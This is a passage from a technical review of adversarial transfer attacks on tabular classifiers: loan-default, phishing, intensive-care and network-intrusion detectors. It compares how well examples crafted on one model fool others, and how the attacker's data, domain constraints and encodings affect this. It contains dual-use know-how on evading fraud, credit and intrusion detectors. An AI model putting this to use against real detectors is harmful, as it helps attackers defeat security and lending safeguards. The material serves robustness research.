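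How well attacks transfer from one model to another is a poor predictor of how well they transfer in the opposite direction. Examples made on RLN reduce XGBoost's recall from 67.9 to 11.8 percent, but examples made on XGBoost reduce RLN's recall only from 68.1 to 30.3 percent. The gap is wider between VIME and TabPFN. TabPFN's recall is 9.9 percent on examples made on VIME, while VIME's recall is 47.5 percent on examples made on TabPFN.

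Attacks do not transfer especially well between models of the same family. The random forest and XGBoost are each the worst source in the table for attacking the other. The two foundation models do rather better against each other, but VIME is a stronger source against both. Some models resist transfer from every source. For example, STG, which the table omits, detects 66.0 percent of defaulters without an attack and at least 59.8 percent under any transferred attack.

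The bold figures for the foundation models assume that the attacker has the target's exact context, and the attack weakens considerably without it.

### Results on phishing and intensive care

Transfer is much weaker on URL, although most direct attacks still work:

| Source | RLN | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFN | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
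| RLN | **10.6** | 86.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 17.5 |
| VIME | 59.5 | **47.1** | 80.5 | 72.9 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
| Random forest | 77.8 | 85.5 | **48.3** | 63.0 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| XGBoost | 79.2 | 88.5 | 78.8 | **16.3** | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| TabPFN | 81.3 | 93.8 | 82.2 | 53.1 | **25.4** | 67.2 |
| TabICL | 72.5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 67.9 | **20.3** |

The same set of adversarial examples can sharply reduce one model's detection rate and barely affect another's. On examples crafted against RLN, TabICL detects 17.5 percent of phishing addresses, while VIME still detects 86.6 percent. Examples crafted against TabPFN slightly raise VIME's recall, from 92.5 to 93.8 percent. The two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, also differ in how well they withstand the same attack. TabPFN still detects 63.0 percent of phishing addresses on the RLN examples, and 67.9 percent on examples crafted against TabICL.

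On WIDS, examples made on TabPFN lower TabNet's recall by 32 percentage points, XGBoost's by 23, the random forest's by 20 and TabICL's by 15, while the other four networks lose only 1 to 3 points each. Examples made on XGBoost or TabICL produce a similar pattern, so the foundation models may have learned something closer to what trees learn. This may be because some of the synthetic tables used to pretrain TabICL were generated with XGBoost, but Djilani and colleagues did not test this.

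How well attacks transfer depends more on the dataset than on the choice of models. Of the 72 pairings of a source with a different target on each dataset, transferred examples reduce the target's recall by more than half in 34 on LCLD, 7 on URL and 1 on WIDS. LCLD may be easy to attack because its models perform poorly even without an attack. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification, is 24 to 26 for every model on LCLD but 84 to 94 on URL. Models that separate the classes so badly probably leave many rows close to the decision boundary. On WIDS, direct attacks on the foundation models kept getting stronger when Djilani and colleagues doubled the budget to 1.0, so a larger budget might also increase transfer.

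### Patterns that hold on all three datasets

The figures below give a rough ranking of source models by the average fall in recall, in percentage points, across the eight other models. They are calculated from the full matrix.

| Source | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 49 | 23 | 10 |
| RLN | 46 | 40 | 7 |
| TabTransformer | 43 | 40 | 14 |
| TabNet | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 28 | 19 | 12 |
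| XGBoost | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| TabICL | 23 | 19 | 13 |
| Random forest | 20 | 19 | 4 |
| STG | 9 | 23 | 6 |

TabTransformer is the only source near the top on all three datasets. VIME leads only on LCLD, and RLN drops from second on LCLD to seventh on WIDS. STG's average on LCLD is low partly because CAA seldom fooled STG itself. The foundation models rank in the middle on LCLD and URL but second and third on WIDS, where TabICL is the best source against XGBoost. They are therefore usable sources, but not generally better than a conventional network.

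On every dataset, adversarial examples made on RLN, STG, TabTransformer or VIME lower XGBoost's recall more than XGBoost's examples lower the network's own recall. On URL, for instance, TabTransformer's examples lower XGBoost's recall by 51 points, while XGBoost's examples lower TabTransformer's by 18. TabNet follows this pattern on LCLD but not on the other two datasets. On every dataset, examples made on either foundation model also transfer better to XGBoost than examples made on the random forest.

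The first of these patterns has at least two explanations. A network may be more sensitive to broad trends in the data that trees also follow, while a tree's weaknesses depend on the exact positions of its thresholds. The pattern may also come from the attacks, because CAPGD uses the budget to make the network as wrong as possible, while MOEVA also tries to keep the change small. An example that barely fools its source has less margin for fooling another model, as with the two trees that split on income at 0.50 and 0.55. Running MOEVA alone on the networks too, and comparing how well the examples transfer, would help to separate the two explanations. The attack can't be the only cause, because nearly all of TabNet's examples on LCLD also come from the gradient stage, and they transfer much less well than RLN's.

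The five seeds changed only the random choices within the attack, and the standard deviations across them are at most about 2 points. Each dataset has only one trained model per architecture. A second RLN trained on the same loans might transfer differently, so a difference between two cells is weaker evidence than a pattern that holds across several models and datasets.

### When a transferred example beats the direct attack

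On LCLD, the random forest detects 27.5 percent of defaulters under direct attack, but only 7.8 percent when the adversarial examples are made on RLN and 6.5 percent when they are made on VIME. Examples transferred from these two models therefore seem to work better against the forest than a direct attack.

A perfect direct attack would have left the forest with 6.5 percent or less, because VIME's examples met the same budget and rules and so were available to it. The 27.5 percent left by the direct attack therefore reflects how well MOEVA searched, and it overstates the forest's robustness. Even 6.5 percent is only an upper limit, since another attack could fool the forest on more rows.

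There is good evidence that MOEVA is weak on these loans. When Simonetto and colleagues attacked their VIME network on LCLD with each method separately, MOEVA reduced its recall to 24.1 percent and CAPGD to 2.6 percent. MOEVA's search missed adversarial examples for about a fifth of the defaulters, even though CAPGD could find them easily using gradients. The forest has no gradient to follow, and its recall after the attack is similar to the network's under MOEVA. On TabTransformer, however, MOEVA was the stronger attack, reducing recall to 10.7 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for CAPGD.

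A forest is also hard to attack with this kind of search, because many small mutations cross no threshold and leave its output unchanged, so the search can't tell which ones to keep. A gradient attack on a network can move several features together in a useful direction, and the result may cross many of the forest's thresholds at once. More search iterations would probably help. Djilani and colleagues report that the number of MOEVA iterations matters mainly on URL and for the random forest and XGBoost.

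The random forest's anomaly appears only on LCLD. On URL, the direct attack reduces the forest to 48.3 percent, while the best transferred examples reduce it only to 76.3 percent. On WIDS, even without an attack, the forest detects only 49.3 percent of the patients who died. Examples made on TabNet reduce this to 11.9 percent, close to the direct attack's 11.0 percent.

Across all three datasets, a transferred attack beats the direct one in 7 of 216 pairings. Three of these are against the forest on LCLD, where TabTransformer's examples also beat the direct attack. One is effectively a tie: VIME's examples leave XGBoost at 10.2 percent, compared with 10.3 for the direct attack. The other three are against TabICL, which does have gradients, once on LCLD and twice on URL.

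On URL, following another model's gradients was far more effective against TabICL than following its own. CAPGD alone lowered TabICL's recall only from 96.7 to 82.9 percent, and MOEVA accounted for most of the drop to about 20 percent. Adversarial examples crafted on RLN, nearly all of them found by CAPGD, left TabICL at 17.5 percent. Both foundation models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree on LCLD, where CAPGD alone left TabPFN at 22.4 percent and TabICL at 18.5, while examples crafted on VIME left both below 10.

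### TabPFN and two linear models

Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, found the same weakness in direct gradient attacks on TabPFN, using much simpler source models. The study compared the second version of TabPFN with a logistic regression and a linear SVM on five small public datasets with only numerical features and no domain constraints. The attacks used an L-infinity budget on standardised features, so every feature could move by up to the same amount.

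His most thorough test used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which record 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and 10 random restarts. TabPFN looked much more robust than the linear models when attacked directly. With a budget of 0.5, the attack fooled TabPFN on 24 of the 142 test rows, the logistic regression on 94 and the SVM on 101. But 96.8 percent of the examples that fooled the logistic regression also fooled TabPFN, as did 95.0 percent of those that fooled the SVM.

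The table below gives Scholten's results for the logistic regression at the same budget. It includes counts of transferred examples, calculated from his transfer rates, because they are clearer than the percentages.

| Dataset | Test rows | TabPFN fooled by direct attack | Logistic regression fooled by direct attack | Of these examples, also fool TabPFN | Share of TabPFN's examples that fool the logistic regression |
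|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 142 | 24 | 94 | 91 | 70.8% |
| Spambase | 1,151 | 479 | 971 | 955 | 61.8% |
| Connectionist Bench | 52 | 4 | 43 | 38 | 50.0% |
| Ionosphere | 88 | 50 | 76 | 61 | 66.0% |
| Haberman | 77 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 50.0% |

On Wisconsin, the logistic regression's examples fooled TabPFN on 91 rows, nearly four times as many as the direct attack did. TabPFN had already misclassified at most three of those rows. TabPFN's apparent advantage over the logistic regression almost disappears. Scholten also varied the direct attack and found that extra restarts helped more than extra steps, which suggests that the attack was getting stuck on local peaks. None of the settings he tried matched the transferred examples.

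Spambase, a collection of emails described mostly by word frequencies, repeats the Wisconsin result on a larger sample. The evidence from the other datasets is less clear:

- Connectionist Bench, a set of sonar readings, has only 52 test rows, and the transfer rate from the logistic regression rose from 50 percent at a budget of 0.25 to 88 percent at 0.5.
- On Ionosphere, a set of radar returns, transfer was similar in both directions. At a budget of 0.25, it was stronger from TabPFN to the linear models than the other way round. TabPFN was also more than ten percentage points more accurate than the linear models, which Scholten suggests may have played a part.
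- On Haberman, which concerns survival after breast cancer surgery, TabPFN never looked more robust in the first place. It misclassified 23 of the 77 rows without any attack, so the four transferred successes mean very little.

To save computation, Scholten used the single-step fast gradient sign method on all of these datasets except Wisconsin. That step is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model but a weak attack on TabPFN. On his synthetic data, TabPFN's advantage over the linear models largely disappeared when he replaced the single-step attack with projected gradient descent. The gaps between direct and transferred attacks on Spambase and Connectionist Bench are therefore probably too large, and Wisconsin is the better guide.

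The L-infinity norm probably helped too, because it lets examples transfer between models that agree only on which direction to move each feature, as the two lenders' models did. An L2 attack that must also obey domain constraints is a harder test. On URL, where CAA combined such an attack with a search, attacking TabPFN directly cut its recall to 25.4 percent, while transferred examples never cut it below 62.5 percent. Scholten's result is best read as a warning against judging a foundation model by gradient attacks alone.

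### Fraud and intrusion detectors

Transfer attacks seem most likely in practice in fraud and intrusion detection, because the attacker has a clear motive and rarely has access to the detector. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) studies transferable attacks on card-fraud detection.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) covers intrusion detection, with far more target models but only one source model, a neural network with two hidden layers. Alatawi used 6.3 million records of network connections, 18 percent of them malicious. She ran eight attacks on the source model to make adversarial examples from the malicious records, then tested these examples on 14 other detectors.

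| Detector | Malicious rows detected, no attack | Malicious rows detected, adversarial rows included | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 32 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 69% | 28 |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 23 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 87% | 11 |
| Second neural network | 91% | 80% | 11 |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 67% | 11 |

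These falls understate the effect on the adversarial rows, because the second column of percentages also includes malicious rows that nobody altered. On average, 41 percent of the adversarial rows passed as normal traffic before Alatawi added any defences. A fall can also be small because the detector already missed many malicious rows. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, lost only 7 points, but it had detected just 43 percent of malicious rows to begin with.

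The random forest lost almost as much recall as the network Alatawi used to make the examples, and nearly three times as much as the other neural network. This agrees with Djilani and colleagues' finding that examples can transfer well from a network to trees. The tree-based detectors also differed widely. LightGBM lost 11 points of recall and the random forest 32, so an attacker who knows only that a detector uses trees can't be sure how much recall it will lose.

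Alatawi's experiment is less realistic than the one on LCLD because her attacks changed the scaled features directly, and she did not test whether real network traffic could produce the altered records. Her results also pool eight attacks with different aims. Some, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change that fools the source model, which makes transfer less likely.

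## How much of the target's training data must the attacker share?

In Djilani and colleagues' comparison of nine models, the source and the target always drew on the same training set. A real attacker may have only part of the target's data, or none of it. For someone attacking a lender's model, there are four levels of data knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same rows | the rows that the target learned from | the lender trained on a public file |
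| Subset | some of those rows | part of the lender's file has leaked |
| Fresh rows | other rows from the same distribution | other loans by the same lender |
| Different dataset | another organisation's records for the same task | a second bank's loans |

### Why different data weaken transfer

Models trained on different rows learn different decision boundaries, because each fits some chance patterns in its own sample. Adversarial examples transfer less well between them than between models trained on the same rows, which share some of these patterns. Transfer weakens further when the samples are small, because chance patterns then have more influence. Even models trained on the same rows usually aren't identical, because their architectures and random starting weights also differ.

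Training on different rows can also change how features are scaled. Suppose both models divide each feature by its range, and loans run from zero to $30,000 in the attacker's sample and from zero to $40,000 in the lender's. A change of 0.025 on the attacker's scale is $750, which is about 0.019 on the lender's. Researchers can introduce a separate error if they pass the scaled row to the target without first converting it back to its original units. A scaled income of 0.28 means $42,000 when incomes run from zero to $150,000, but $70,000 when they run from zero to $250,000.

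A difference in class balance shifts the decision boundary even if the models are otherwise identical. Suppose that 20 percent of the attacker's training rows are defaulters, while the lender has rebalanced its data so that half are. The odds of default are then 0.25 in her data and 1 in the lender's. If both models are well-fitted logistic regressions, the lender's gives every applicant four times the odds, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score. If she lowers her own model's score from 0.5 to −0.1, her model approves her, but the lender's model scores the same row at 1.29, a 78 percent probability of default, and rejects it. The example fails even though the gradients of the two scores are identical and their alignment is 1. If her data were rebalanced instead of the lender's, the same gap would help her.

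Drawing new rows from the same distribution mostly changes the sampling noise. A different dataset can change all three, as well as the underlying pattern, because a second bank's customers may default for different reasons.

### The same foundation model with a different context

Foundation models make it possible to isolate the effect of sharing training rows, because the source and target can be the same pretrained network and differ only in the labelled rows they receive as context. Djilani and colleagues gave the source 10 percent of the target's context, a new set of 10,000 rows from the full training set, or the target's exact context. They then attacked the source with CAA and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the target. The table shows how often the target still detected defaulters, phishing addresses or patients who died, as percentages with standard deviations.

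| Dataset | Model | No attack | 10% of the context | New rows | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFN | 59.6 | 46.0 ± 6.0 | 32.6 ± 10.1 | 9.2 ± 0.4 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 43.4 ± 11.8 | 27.9 ± 2.7 | 10.1 ± 0.4 |
| URL | TabPFN | 97.0 | 62.2 ± 12.5 | – | 25.4 ± 1.2 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 53.5 ± 9.7 | – | 20.3 ± 0.8 |
| WIDS | TabPFN | 70.5 | 36.9 ± 6.3 | 35.4 ± 2.8 | 30.8 ± 1.0 |
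| WIDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 50.4 ± 5.5 | 40.3 ± 1.7 | 30.5 ± 0.7 |

URL has no result for new rows because its whole training set is already in the context.

The exact-context column in effect shows a direct attack, because a source with the same weights and context as the target is a perfect copy of it. The figures match those for direct attacks in the nine-model comparison.

On LCLD, the attack is much weaker when the attacker lacks the target's exact context. With new loans as context, she achieves 54 percent of the direct attack's effect on TabPFN's recall, and with a tenth of the target's context she achieves 27 percent. On WIDS, the corresponding figures for TabPFN are 88 and 85 percent. TabICL is more sensitive to the context than TabPFN on WIDS, at 78 and 56 percent.

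The paper's text on LCLD contradicts this table. It states that more rows from the same distribution help the attacker more than the target's exact context does, but TabPFN's recall is 9.2 percent when the attacker has the exact context and 32.6 percent when the attacker has the new rows. The statement would be correct if it compared the new rows with the 10 percent subset.

The standard deviations reach 12.5 points, compared with about 2 in the cross-model results, probably because each seed draws a different context. The difference between 36.9 and 35.4 for TabPFN on WIDS could easily be noise, but the gap between new rows and the exact context on LCLD is too large to be noise.

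The WIDS results may also overstate the attacker's success. The "new" rows come from the same full training set as the target's context, and Djilani and colleagues don't mention removing rows already in that context. The overlap hardly matters on LCLD, because two random draws of 10,000 from 915,000 loans share only about 109. WIDS has 91,713 patients in total, so two such draws would share more than a tenth of their rows. The overlap among patients who died could be much larger if the researchers balanced the classes in each context, since the dataset has only about 7,900 deaths.

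In all four cases where both results exist, 10,000 new rows worked better for the attacker on average than a tenth of the target's own rows. This suggests that having enough data matters more than having the target's own rows, but separating the two effects would require a further comparison with a small set of new rows. Context size also affects the attack itself. On LCLD, TabPFN was harder to attack directly with 1,000 loans in its context than with 10,000, so a source with a small context may produce fewer successful examples to begin with.

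An attacker also doesn't need to copy the target's model. On LCLD, examples from VIME lowered TabPFN's recall almost as far as examples from a second TabPFN with the target's exact context, and much further than examples from a second TabPFN with new loans. VIME's training set included every loan in the target's context. On WIDS, however, examples from a second TabPFN with new rows left the target's recall at 35.4 percent, while those from the best of the other eight models left it at 46.2 percent.

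### Conventional networks in ten scenarios

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, had already tested conventional networks at three of the four levels, using an earlier version of CAA. They defined five scenarios:

| Scenario | Access to the target | Data |
|---|---|---|
| A | full, including gradients | full training set |
| B | queries only | full training set |
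| C | none | full training set |
| D | none | 10 percent of the training set |
| E | none | a set from the same distribution |

Each of the five scenarios has one version in which the attacker knows the domain constraints and one in which she doesn't, making ten versions in all. Scenarios C, D and E are the transfer attacks. The researchers attacked RLN, TabTransformer and VIME, each with examples made on the other two. They used the LCLD, URL and CTU datasets. CTU is the table of network traffic with 360 constraints.

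The next table gives the recall of normally trained targets when the attacker knows the constraints.

| Dataset | Target | No attack | A: direct | C: full set | D: 10% | E: same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | RLN | 68.1 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 70.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 66.6 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 36.6 | 28.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.3 | 39.7 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
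| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.8 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 40.5 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 86.1 |

Losing access to the target model hurts the attacker more than losing its training rows. Switching from the target to another architecture trained on the same data raises the target's recall by 10 to 35 points. Training that substitute on fresh rows changes recall by a further −3 to +12 points. TabTransformer on LCLD is slightly easier to fool with fresh rows than with the original ones.

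The 10 percent subset is worse for the attacker than fresh rows in all six cases, as it was for the foundation models. But the nine-model comparison suggests that even a very small subset can be useful. In that comparison, TabPFN's context held about 1 percent of XGBoost's training loans, and its adversarial examples still cut XGBoost's recall by more than half.

The source model has a large effect that these averages don't show. In scenario C on URL, TabTransformer's recall ranged from 14.6 to 57.2 percent across the two sources and five seeds. The source probably explains most of that range, since Djilani and colleagues later found that TabTransformer's recall was 13.9 percent on examples made with RLN and 54.1 percent on examples made with VIME. For this target, the choice of source model affects recall more than whether the attacker has the target's training rows.

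On CTU, the transferred examples did not lower any target's recall, whatever data the attacker had. This is limited evidence against transfer, because CAA leaves a row unchanged if it can't fool the source. It fooled RLN on only about 4 percent of the malicious connections and TabTransformer on none. Those were the two sources used against VIME, so VIME was tested on very few altered rows. The results for RLN and TabTransformer are more informative, because CAA reduced VIME's own recall from 95.1 to 40.8 percent, yet the examples from VIME fooled neither of them. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled both settings of the evolutionary search, RLN's recall under a direct attack fell to 1 percent, so a stronger attack on the source might produce examples that transfer.

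Adversarial training of the target removed most of the transfer at every level of attacker access to the training data. On URL, the adversarially trained targets still detected 86 to 90 percent of phishing addresses in scenarios C, D and E, compared with 93 to 95 percent without an attack. On LCLD, RLN and TabTransformer each lost less than one point of recall. VIME remained vulnerable on LCLD, where its recall fell from 65.4 percent to 38.1 when the attacker had the full training set, 45.5 with the subset and 40.0 with fresh rows.

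These tests used source models with standard training. Adversarially trained image classifiers are vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples, so an attacker who suspects that the target was adversarially trained might do better by training her source model that way too.

### What the attacker loses without the constraints

On LCLD, attacks barely transferred when the attacker did not know the constraints. Every normally trained target stayed within about 2 points of its original recall in scenarios C, D and E. In scenario C, not knowing the constraints reduced the attack's effectiveness by 38 to 49 points, whereas replacing the target's training rows with fresh ones reduced it by at most 5. A borrower attacking these models would gain much more from learning how the lender calculates the instalment than from obtaining its exact training file.

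This loss has little to do with differences between the models. Even with full access to the target, an attacker who didn't know the constraints reduced RLN's recall only to 54.2 percent and barely changed the recall of the other two. Simonetto and colleagues count any row that breaks a constraint as a failed attack, so most of her examples probably failed for that reason rather than because of poor transfer.

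On URL, an attacker lacking the same knowledge did at most 7 points worse against normally trained targets and slightly better against VIME. The researchers conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs" domain knowledge on all three datasets, but their figures support this only for LCLD. The CTU results are not evidence either way, because transfer failed there even when the attacker knew the rules. LCLD and URL probably differ because LCLD has exact equations, which a random change will almost always break, while URL's rules are inequalities and simple conditions that many changes satisfy by chance.

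### A different dataset for the same task

Simonetto and colleagues suggest that scenario E can represent an attacker who uses one bank's public data against another bank. This favors the attacker, because a fresh sample of Lending Club loans has the same columns as the original, nearly the same ranges and the same share of defaulters. A second bank may lend to different people, record different facts about them and define default differently.

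Image researchers have tested this level more directly. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe running into the problem when they tried to test large companies' models through their public interfaces. They needed data to train a source model, but had no idea what the companies had used. Their framework, DUMB, varies the dataset source, the model architecture and the balance of the classes separately. Each one either matches between attacker and target or differs, which gives eight cases:

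| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same |
| C2 | same | same | different |
| C3 | same | different | same |
| C4 | same | different | different |
| C5 | different | same | same |
| C6 | different | same | different |
| C7 | different | different | same |
| C8 | different | different | different |

For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, the researchers collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing. They removed duplicates, checked the images by hand, and kept 10,000 in each set. They trained three architectures at four levels of class balance and ran about 13,000 tests.

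Mismatches in dataset source, architecture and class balance all weakened the attacks, and a mismatch in class balance could weaken them greatly. Attacks on the rarer class also seemed easier than attacks on the common one. The same happens in the logistic regression example, where a model that has seen few defaulters already tends towards approval, so a defaulter needs a smaller change to be approved. The same people cleaned both sets of images, so the sets were probably more alike than the records of two separate organisations would be.

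The tabular experiments distinguish between shared rows and fresh rows from the same source, but DUMB doesn't. None of those experiments uses a different source, so they don't cover C5 to C8. In later image research, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the DUMB framework to detectors of faked images, with the class balance held equal, and argues that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

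Two tables may not have the same columns, whereas researchers can resize any two photographs to the same grid of pixels. Suppose the attacker's data include each applicant's existing debt and the lender's model doesn't use it. Any part of the budget that she uses to change debt is wasted. A column that only the lender has is as much of a problem for her as the features the lender's model computes internally. Even a shared column may need conversion, for example from monthly to annual income. FAIL, an earlier attacker model that Alecci and colleagues describe, treats knowledge of the features as a separate dimension, which DUMB lacks.

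Researchers can keep only the columns that both tables share, but this discards information and may weaken both models. They can also recompute the same features for every dataset from the raw records. NF-UQ-NIDS, the intrusion detection dataset that Alatawi used, is an example of the second approach. It combines several older datasets, including ordinary network traffic and traffic from connected devices, using one set of features based on NetFlow, a standard way of summarising network connections.

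Alatawi used the merged collection as a single dataset, so her results concern transfer between models and don't show what happens when an attacker has data from another network. The same collection could be used to test this by training the source on records from one of the original datasets and the target on records from another, then trying the source's adversarial examples on the target. The matching features would remove one obstacle, but the networks would still differ in normal traffic, mix of attacks and class balance. To find out which difference weakens transfer, a researcher would have to run the test first with the same class balance in both datasets, then with the original proportions.

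## How do feature types, encodings and constraints change transfer?

Even an attacker whose table has the same columns as the lender's can't change them all freely. Some are immutable, some hold categories, and others must change together. These restrictions can never make the best possible direct attack stronger, but they can make a transferred attack either stronger or weaker.

### Features the attacker cannot change

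In the earlier example of two linear models, the source had weights of 2 for the loan amount and 1 for the existing debt, the target had weights of 1 and 2, and the attacker had an L2 budget of 0.3. Suppose the attacker can now change only one of the two features, so she spends the whole budget on it.

| Features she can change | Reductions computed on the source (amount, debt) | Fall in source's score | Fall in target's score, transferred attack | Fall in target's score, direct attack |
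|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.268, 0.134 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.671 |
| Debt only | 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Amount only | 0.3, 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Freezing the loan amount cuts the attack's effect on the source by more than half but raises its effect on the target from 0.537 to 0.6. With both features free, the attacker puts most of her budget into the amount because her own model gives it more weight. Freezing the amount forces her to change only the debt, which has more weight in the lender's model. Freezing the debt instead lowers the effect on the target to 0.3.

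The gradient formula covers both cases if we keep only the mutable features. Let s′ and t′ be the parts of the source and target gradients that belong to those features, and θ′ the angle between them. The target's loss then rises by approximately ε ‖t′‖ cos θ′. Freezing a feature never lengthens t′, so it never helps a direct attack on the target. The cosine can rise or fall. Here it rises from 0.8 to 1 because only one feature can change, and moving it in the same direction raises both models' losses. If the two models' weights on that feature had opposite signs, the cosine would be −1, and any change that raised the source's loss would lower the target's.

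Freezing a feature can even reverse which model the attack fools. Suppose an applicant scores 0.5 on her own model and 0.55 on the lender's, and a positive score means rejection. With both features free, her own model approves her at −0.171 and the lender's rejects her at 0.013. With the amount frozen, her own model still rejects her at 0.2, but the lender's approves her at −0.05. An experiment that tests the lender's model only on examples that fooled her own would miss this success.

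### Categories and their encodings

An attacker can lower an income by a dollar, but she can't move a loan's purpose slightly away from "medical". She has to replace the category, and her source model decides which replacement looks best. Suppose that both lenders use linear models with a separate weight for each purpose:

| Purpose | Weight in the source | Weight in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Medical (the original) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
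| Car | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Home improvement | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The attack chooses home improvement, which lowers the source's score by 0.5 but raises the target's by 0.1. Choosing a car would have lowered the source's score by 0.4 and the target's by 0.5. A difference of 0.1 between two source weights therefore determines whether the example helps or harms the applicant when used against the target. With a numeric feature, a difference that small would only slightly change the direction of the attack.

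Jumping to a new category also has an advantage, because it often moves the row well past the source model's decision boundary. This extra margin should help the example fool a second model if both models treat the new category similarly.

The encoding determines how far a change of category moves the input. In one-hot columns, every change has an L2 length of √2. An integer encoding numbers the categories and scales the codes to run from 0 to 1. If the loan purposes are numbered alphabetically (car, debt consolidation, home improvement, medical, wedding), medical is 0.75. It is 0.25 away from home improvement and wedding, 0.5 from debt consolidation, and 0.75 from car. Starting from medical with a budget of 0.5, an attacker using integer codes can reach every purpose except car, the one that would have fooled the target, but with one-hot columns she can't change the purpose at all. Numbering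 the purposes in a different order would change which ones she can reach with integer codes, even though the loan would be the same.

Integer codes also give a gradient attack a misleading direction. A derivative with respect to the code measures the effect of moving the purpose from "home improvement" towards "medical", which is meaningless for an unordered category. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov et al., 2020) makes this objection but still uses integer codes in its own attack. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev et al., 2024) follows it, because an attack on one-hot columns may switch on two options of the same category at once. Neither paper repeats its attack with the other encoding, so their experiments don't show how much the encoding changes transfer.

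An attacker may be limited by money rather than distance. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) proposes replacing the norm with a cost c(x, x′), such as the dollars a fraudster must spend to send a payment from an iPhone rather than an Android phone. Raising a value may cost a different amount than lowering it, and the costs of several changes add up. Re-encoding the table doesn't change the cost, because the cost depends on the original values.

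Costs can change which feature a transferred attack modifies, just as freezing a feature can. In the example of the two linear models, suppose the attacker has 0.3 units of money and a unit of change in either feature costs one unit. She spends everything on the loan amount, and the target's score falls by 0.3, half as much as in a direct attack. If changing the loan amount costs three times as much, changing the debt lowers her own model's score more per unit of money. She then spends everything on the debt, and the target's score falls by 0.6, as much as in a direct attack.

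### An attack built for mixed columns

Mathov and colleagues begin with a definition of a valid example. Let y be the row's true class and I the set of immutable features. An altered row x* is valid if

P(X = x* | y) > τ and x*ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in I,

where τ is a small threshold. The first condition asks whether such a row could plausibly occur in its true class, and the second keeps the immutable features as they were. A household with 2.5 children fails the first condition because of a single column. A person whose year of birth comes after the year of death also fails it, although each year is possible by itself.

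Their source model has two parts. A neural network f, the embedding, turns each mixed row into a short list of continuous numbers: four for home credit, 20 for intensive care and 15 for Airbnb. They train it to place rows of the same class close together and rows of different classes far apart. They then freeze it and train a single layer on top to make the prediction. The attack minimises

adversarial loss + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂,

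which favours changes that fool the source while staying close to the original row in the embedding. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Compute the source's gradient and choose the mutable feature with the largest value, skipping any feature already chosen.
2. Compute a step for all the features chosen so far and apply it.
3. Replace each value with one that its column allows, for example by making it a whole number.
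4. Stop if the row now fools the source. Otherwise start another round.

Step 3 checks each column separately, so the attack enforces only part of the definition. For example, the check would still accept a year of birth later than the year of death. The embedding term discourages such combinations but doesn't rule them out, and Mathov and colleagues leave measuring how well it works to later research.

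The study tested adversarial examples made from 500 rows of each dataset on three tree-based target models. The attacker had the target's training data. Figures in parentheses come from a second version of the attack.

| Dataset | Features (immutable) | Average number changed | Fooled the source | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home credit | 52 (22) | 2.3 | 98.2% | 38.3% (44.3%) | 35.9% (42.2%) | 38.2% (47.5%) |
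| Intensive care | 126 (81) | 3.5 | 94.4% | 27.0% (36.3%) | 20.4% (36.3%) | 23.6% (60.5%) |
| Airbnb | 157 (48) | 5.3 | 99.8% | 14.4% (29.8%) | 18.8% (32.9%) | 21.4% (31.5%) |

The attack almost always fooled its source model, but most of the examples did not fool the tree models. In the second version, step 1 chooses features by their importance in the target model. The figures in parentheses are therefore not pure transfer rates, because the attacker knows something about the target's internals.

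Mathov and colleagues set the limit on the number of changed features (the L0 limit) to the number of mutable features (30, 45 and 109), so it didn't really restrict the attack. The attack changed few features on average because of the stopping rule in step 4. That rule probably also reduces transfer, since it leaves little margin. An L0 limit also doesn't restrict how far each number moves. On home credit, the attack changed an average of only 0.67 numeric features per row, but the numeric changes added up to an average of 6.7, presumably on the scaled features. That is about 10 units for each number changed, which is very large if one unit is a standard deviation.

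It isn't quite clear which denominator the transfer rates use. The paper describes them as shares of the examples generated in the attack on the source. But the three basic rates on the intensive care data give whole numbers of rows (135, 102 and 118) only if the denominator is all 500 rows, while two of the home credit rates do so only if it is the 491 rows that fooled the source. The choice changes the rates by less than two percentage points here, because nearly every row fooled the source.

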